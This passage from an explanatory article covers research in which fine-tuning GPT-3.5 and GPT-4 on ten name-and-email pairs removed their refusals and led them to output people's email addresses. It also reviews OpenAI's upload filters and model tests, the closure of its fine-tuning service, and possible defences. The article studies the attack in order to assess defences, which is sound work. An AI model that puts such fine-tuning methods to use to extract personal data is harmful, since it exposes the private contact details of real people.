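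GPT-3.5 may have remembered more addresses than GPT-2 did. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, the score on all Enron addresses rose by about a quarter, from 27.65% to 35.19%, while the score on addresses outside enron.com more than doubled, from 1.42% to 3.71%. Larger models seem to gain proportionally more on the addresses that are hardest to guess, and GPT-3.5 is presumably much larger than any GPT-2. Sorting GPT-3.5's 1,000 answers by domain and by whether they fit Enron's usual pattern would show how much more it remembered, but the team published only the total.

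Only two of GPT-4's correct addresses, the ones that weren't easily guessable, are evidence that it remembered them. The other eight could have been remembered or guessed. Even the two may have been guesses. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* doesn't count a username made from the first few letters of each name as easily guessable, but GPT-4 might well guess such a username within five attempts, especially for a famous researcher whose employer it knows. It may equally have memorized the two addresses from the researchers' papers.

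## How did OpenAI respond, and what protects addresses now?

OpenAI acknowledged the GPT-3.5 result to the researchers but said little in public about either study. It later began testing fine-tuned models before customers could use them, though it is unclear from its documentation whether these tests cover contact details. In May 2026 it started closing its fine-tuning service, without giving a reason.

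### What OpenAI said

OpenAI's main public comment was a statement to The New York Times. In the Oman Observer's reprint of the article, a spokesperson says that safe fine-tuning is very important to OpenAI and that the company trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive details about a person, "even if that information is available on the open Internet."

This doesn't address the Indiana team's finding that fine-tuning removes those refusals. OpenAI's website also offered reassurance by comparing its models to a person who has read a book and put it down. But some readers memorize passages, and Nasr's team showed that ChatGPT had memorized parts of its training data, even though a model has no copy of that data to consult.

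Chen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and to Azure AI Studio, the Microsoft service they had used for Llama 2. They mention an acknowledgement only from OpenAI and don't describe any change it made as a result.

OpenAI gave the FAR AI team free credits to use its models for the research, which the team acknowledges in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the team's report.

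### The filter on uploaded data

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 to fine-tuning, it said that its Moderation API, which classifies harmful text, and a system built on GPT-4 would automatically check all training data. Yet the Indiana team had no trouble training GPT-3.5 on real people's email addresses, and described the fine-tuning services as "totally unprotected" in its paper. Both accounts could be accurate, since a filter for violence or hate isn't designed to flag a list of names and addresses.

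The filter on GPT-4 fine-tuning was stricter and blocked two of the Indiana team's datasets when FAR AI tried to use them. It still accepted FAR AI's own file, which contained the real addresses of ten people.

The two blocked datasets suggest that the filter could recognize at least some attempts to extract personal data, but it's hard to be sure because OpenAI tells customers very little about why it rejects a file. One customer quoted the rejection message in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. OpenAI wrote only that too many examples violated its usage policies, or that the file was an attempt to produce outputs that did. The customer had already run every example through the public Moderation API, which flagged none of them.

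### Tests on finished models

OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to all paying developers in August 2024. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company said it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them.

According to OpenAI's later guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in a category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed.

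None of the 13 categories mentions personal data or contact details. Two might cover them, but the guide defines those two only as "sensitive" and "highly sensitive" data that violates OpenAI's policies. It gives no examples and doesn't publish the pass thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether a model fine-tuned on ten pairs of names and email addresses would fail.

For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide describes a further system that classifies requests by risk and can block customers who repeatedly send dangerous ones. The guide says OpenAI currently uses these blocks against suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It doesn't mention requests for personal data.

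Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, but it tests for fewer kinds of harm. A November 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one check on the uploaded data and another on the finished model. Both look for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, none of which appears in a list of ten names and email addresses. The page lists privacy as a risk of fine-tuned models, but neither check covers it.

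### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI announced the closure on 7 May 2026 and has narrowed access in stages:

- From 7 May 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organizations could no longer train new models if they hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs.

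Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set that date at 23 October 2026 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so nobody can now repeat the two experiments on the original models through the standard service. GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions will be retired on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January fine-tuning deadline will normally have little more than a week to use the result.

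OpenAI's deprecations page gives no reason for the closure. A customer who quoted OpenAI's email in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the company wanted to save money. OpenAI hasn't linked the closure to either study, and the closure came more than two years after both.

Fine-tuning is still available elsewhere despite the closure. Microsoft still documented it for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 in November 2025, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and fine-tune it. People who do this on their own computers don't have to send their training data to a provider or submit the finished model for testing, and the developer can't later withdraw their copies.

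A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) argues that offering fine-tuning through an API makes a closed model nearly as risky as an open one. Its researchers removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for $0.20. By that argument, ending the fine-tuning service restores much of the protection that comes from keeping the weights secret.

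### What would have stopped the ten-pair datasets?

Prateek Mittal, a computer scientist at Princeton, told The New York Times that he knew of no commercial language model with strong privacy defences. Developers can protect addresses before, during or after training, and the methods vary widely in cost.

The most direct protection is to remove addresses from the pretraining data. Chen and colleagues call retraining on a clean dataset the fundamental solution, and Llama 2's score of 0% on Enron addresses may be an example of it working. Email addresses are also easier to find automatically than most personal data, because nearly all contain an @ sign. But protecting an existing model this way means repeating its pretraining, which is extremely expensive. Filtering the data for a new model is much cheaper, though it also removes addresses people want others to find, such as a charity's helpline.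 Filtering also wouldn't have prevented guessing, since ten Enron pairs are enough to show any model how the company formed its addresses.

Differentially private training keeps the addresses in the data but limits how much any one record can affect the model. The developer caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

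Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy with small ε and δ, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if any one record had been missing. Unlike refusal training, this protection survives fine-tuning. A customer who doesn't have the record can't use the finished model to learn more about it than the guarantee allows.

Fine-tuning on ten pairs would therefore have recovered very little about an address that appeared in only one record. The protection weakens quickly with repetition, from ε for an address in one record to *k*ε for an address in *k* records, and many Enron addresses appear in more than one email. The model could also still learn Enron's address pattern, which thousands of records share. The main drawback is that the noise can make the model worse at everything else.

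Unlearning can remove addresses from a model without repeating the pretraining. In the one small test in *Sleeping Secrets*, fine-tuning recovered almost nothing after unlearning. A company would still have to know whose addresses to remove. OpenAI could compile such a list for Enron from the public corpus, but hardly for everyone whose address has appeared online.

Screening uploads takes far fewer resources, and a simple search for email addresses would flag a file containing only name-address pairs. But honest customers also upload addresses, for example when they train a support assistant on past conversations. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested a more sophisticated method, an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. It caught only 56.2% of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, the agent would raise about 18 false alarms for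 every harmful job it caught.

Testing the finished model would probably have been the most practical defence. After training on ten pairs, GPT-3.5 gave an address for all 1,000 people it was asked about. A few dozen questions would have exposed this, whatever the training file looked like. A provider could ask about its own employees, with their permission, and wouldn't need to check whether the addresses were right.

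Such a test would also fail some legitimate products, like a staff directory, so someone would have to review the failures. Automated tests can also be unreliable. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that one model had passed OpenAI's tests, but another trained later on the same dataset with the same settings had failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. A model can also pass every test but misbehave in circumstances that only its trainer knows about.

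Chen and colleagues suggest restoring refusal training after the customer's fine-tuning. That should bring back the refusals, but it would take a lot of human labelling.

The last defence is to filter the model's answers. The filter is separate from the model, so fine-tuning can't remove it. In both experiments, it could have blocked any answer containing an email address. But people often use these models to draft emails and fill in forms, so a usable filter would have to let through addresses that the user had supplied. It would still block some harmless answers, such as a shop's public contact address, and it could miss an address written in an unusual form.

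### Harmless training data can weaken privacy too

Screening uploads works best when harmful data is easy to recognize. But in *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also make models mishandle private information. They studied information that a user or a connected tool gives the model, such as emails or medical notes, so their results don't show that harmless fine-tuning makes a model reveal addresses it memorized in pretraining.

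In their main experiment, the team generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant, and in the other it asked for permission first. The team fine-tuned copies of several models on one set of answers or the other, then tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which an assistant has to judge whether sharing something is appropriate.

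Models that had learned to use information freely did 70.2% worse on average than before, and GPT-4o mini did 98.1% worse. Models that had learned to ask first got less than 1.5% worse, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the decline. The first group seems to have learned from office work that they could use any information they had access to, and then applied this where it was inappropriate.

Existing datasets had smaller effects:

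| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| Customer support conversations | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Grade-school maths problems caused almost no change. These figures measure how much less often the models chose the appropriate option on PrivacyLens, not how often a real assistant would leak something.

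The models trained on emotional or customer support conversations scored within 2% of their original results on a general test of harmful behaviour. A provider that ran only that kind of test would have missed the problem, and OpenAI's 13 categories look much closer to such a test than to PrivacyLens. Goel and colleagues reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 24.3% to 14.9% by removing the 10% of emotional conversations that seemed most damaging to privacy from the training data.

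In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh compared small customer support models trained on data with and without personal information. They found that including personal information made the models less safe and more likely to leak.

### Does European data protection law apply to the model itself?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked whether a finished AI model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which works to keep national regulators consistent, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024.

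The answer depends on how easily someone could get personal data out of the model. According to an IAPP summary, the company responsible must show that the chance of this is "insignificant", whether someone attacks the model or simply asks it questions. The company must consider every method that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

National regulators judge case by case whether fine-tuning counts as a likely way to extract data from a model, because the opinion provides a framework and no rulings on particular models. The opinion covers models intended for further fine-tuning, but leaves that question open.

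There is a good argument that it did count in 2023, when anyone could buy GPT-3.5 fine-tuning cheaply. The argument will be weaker once customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs, although OpenAI could still retrain its own models.

A regulator would also need to distinguish memorized addresses from guessed ones, because a correct guess doesn't show that anyone can extract personal data from the model.
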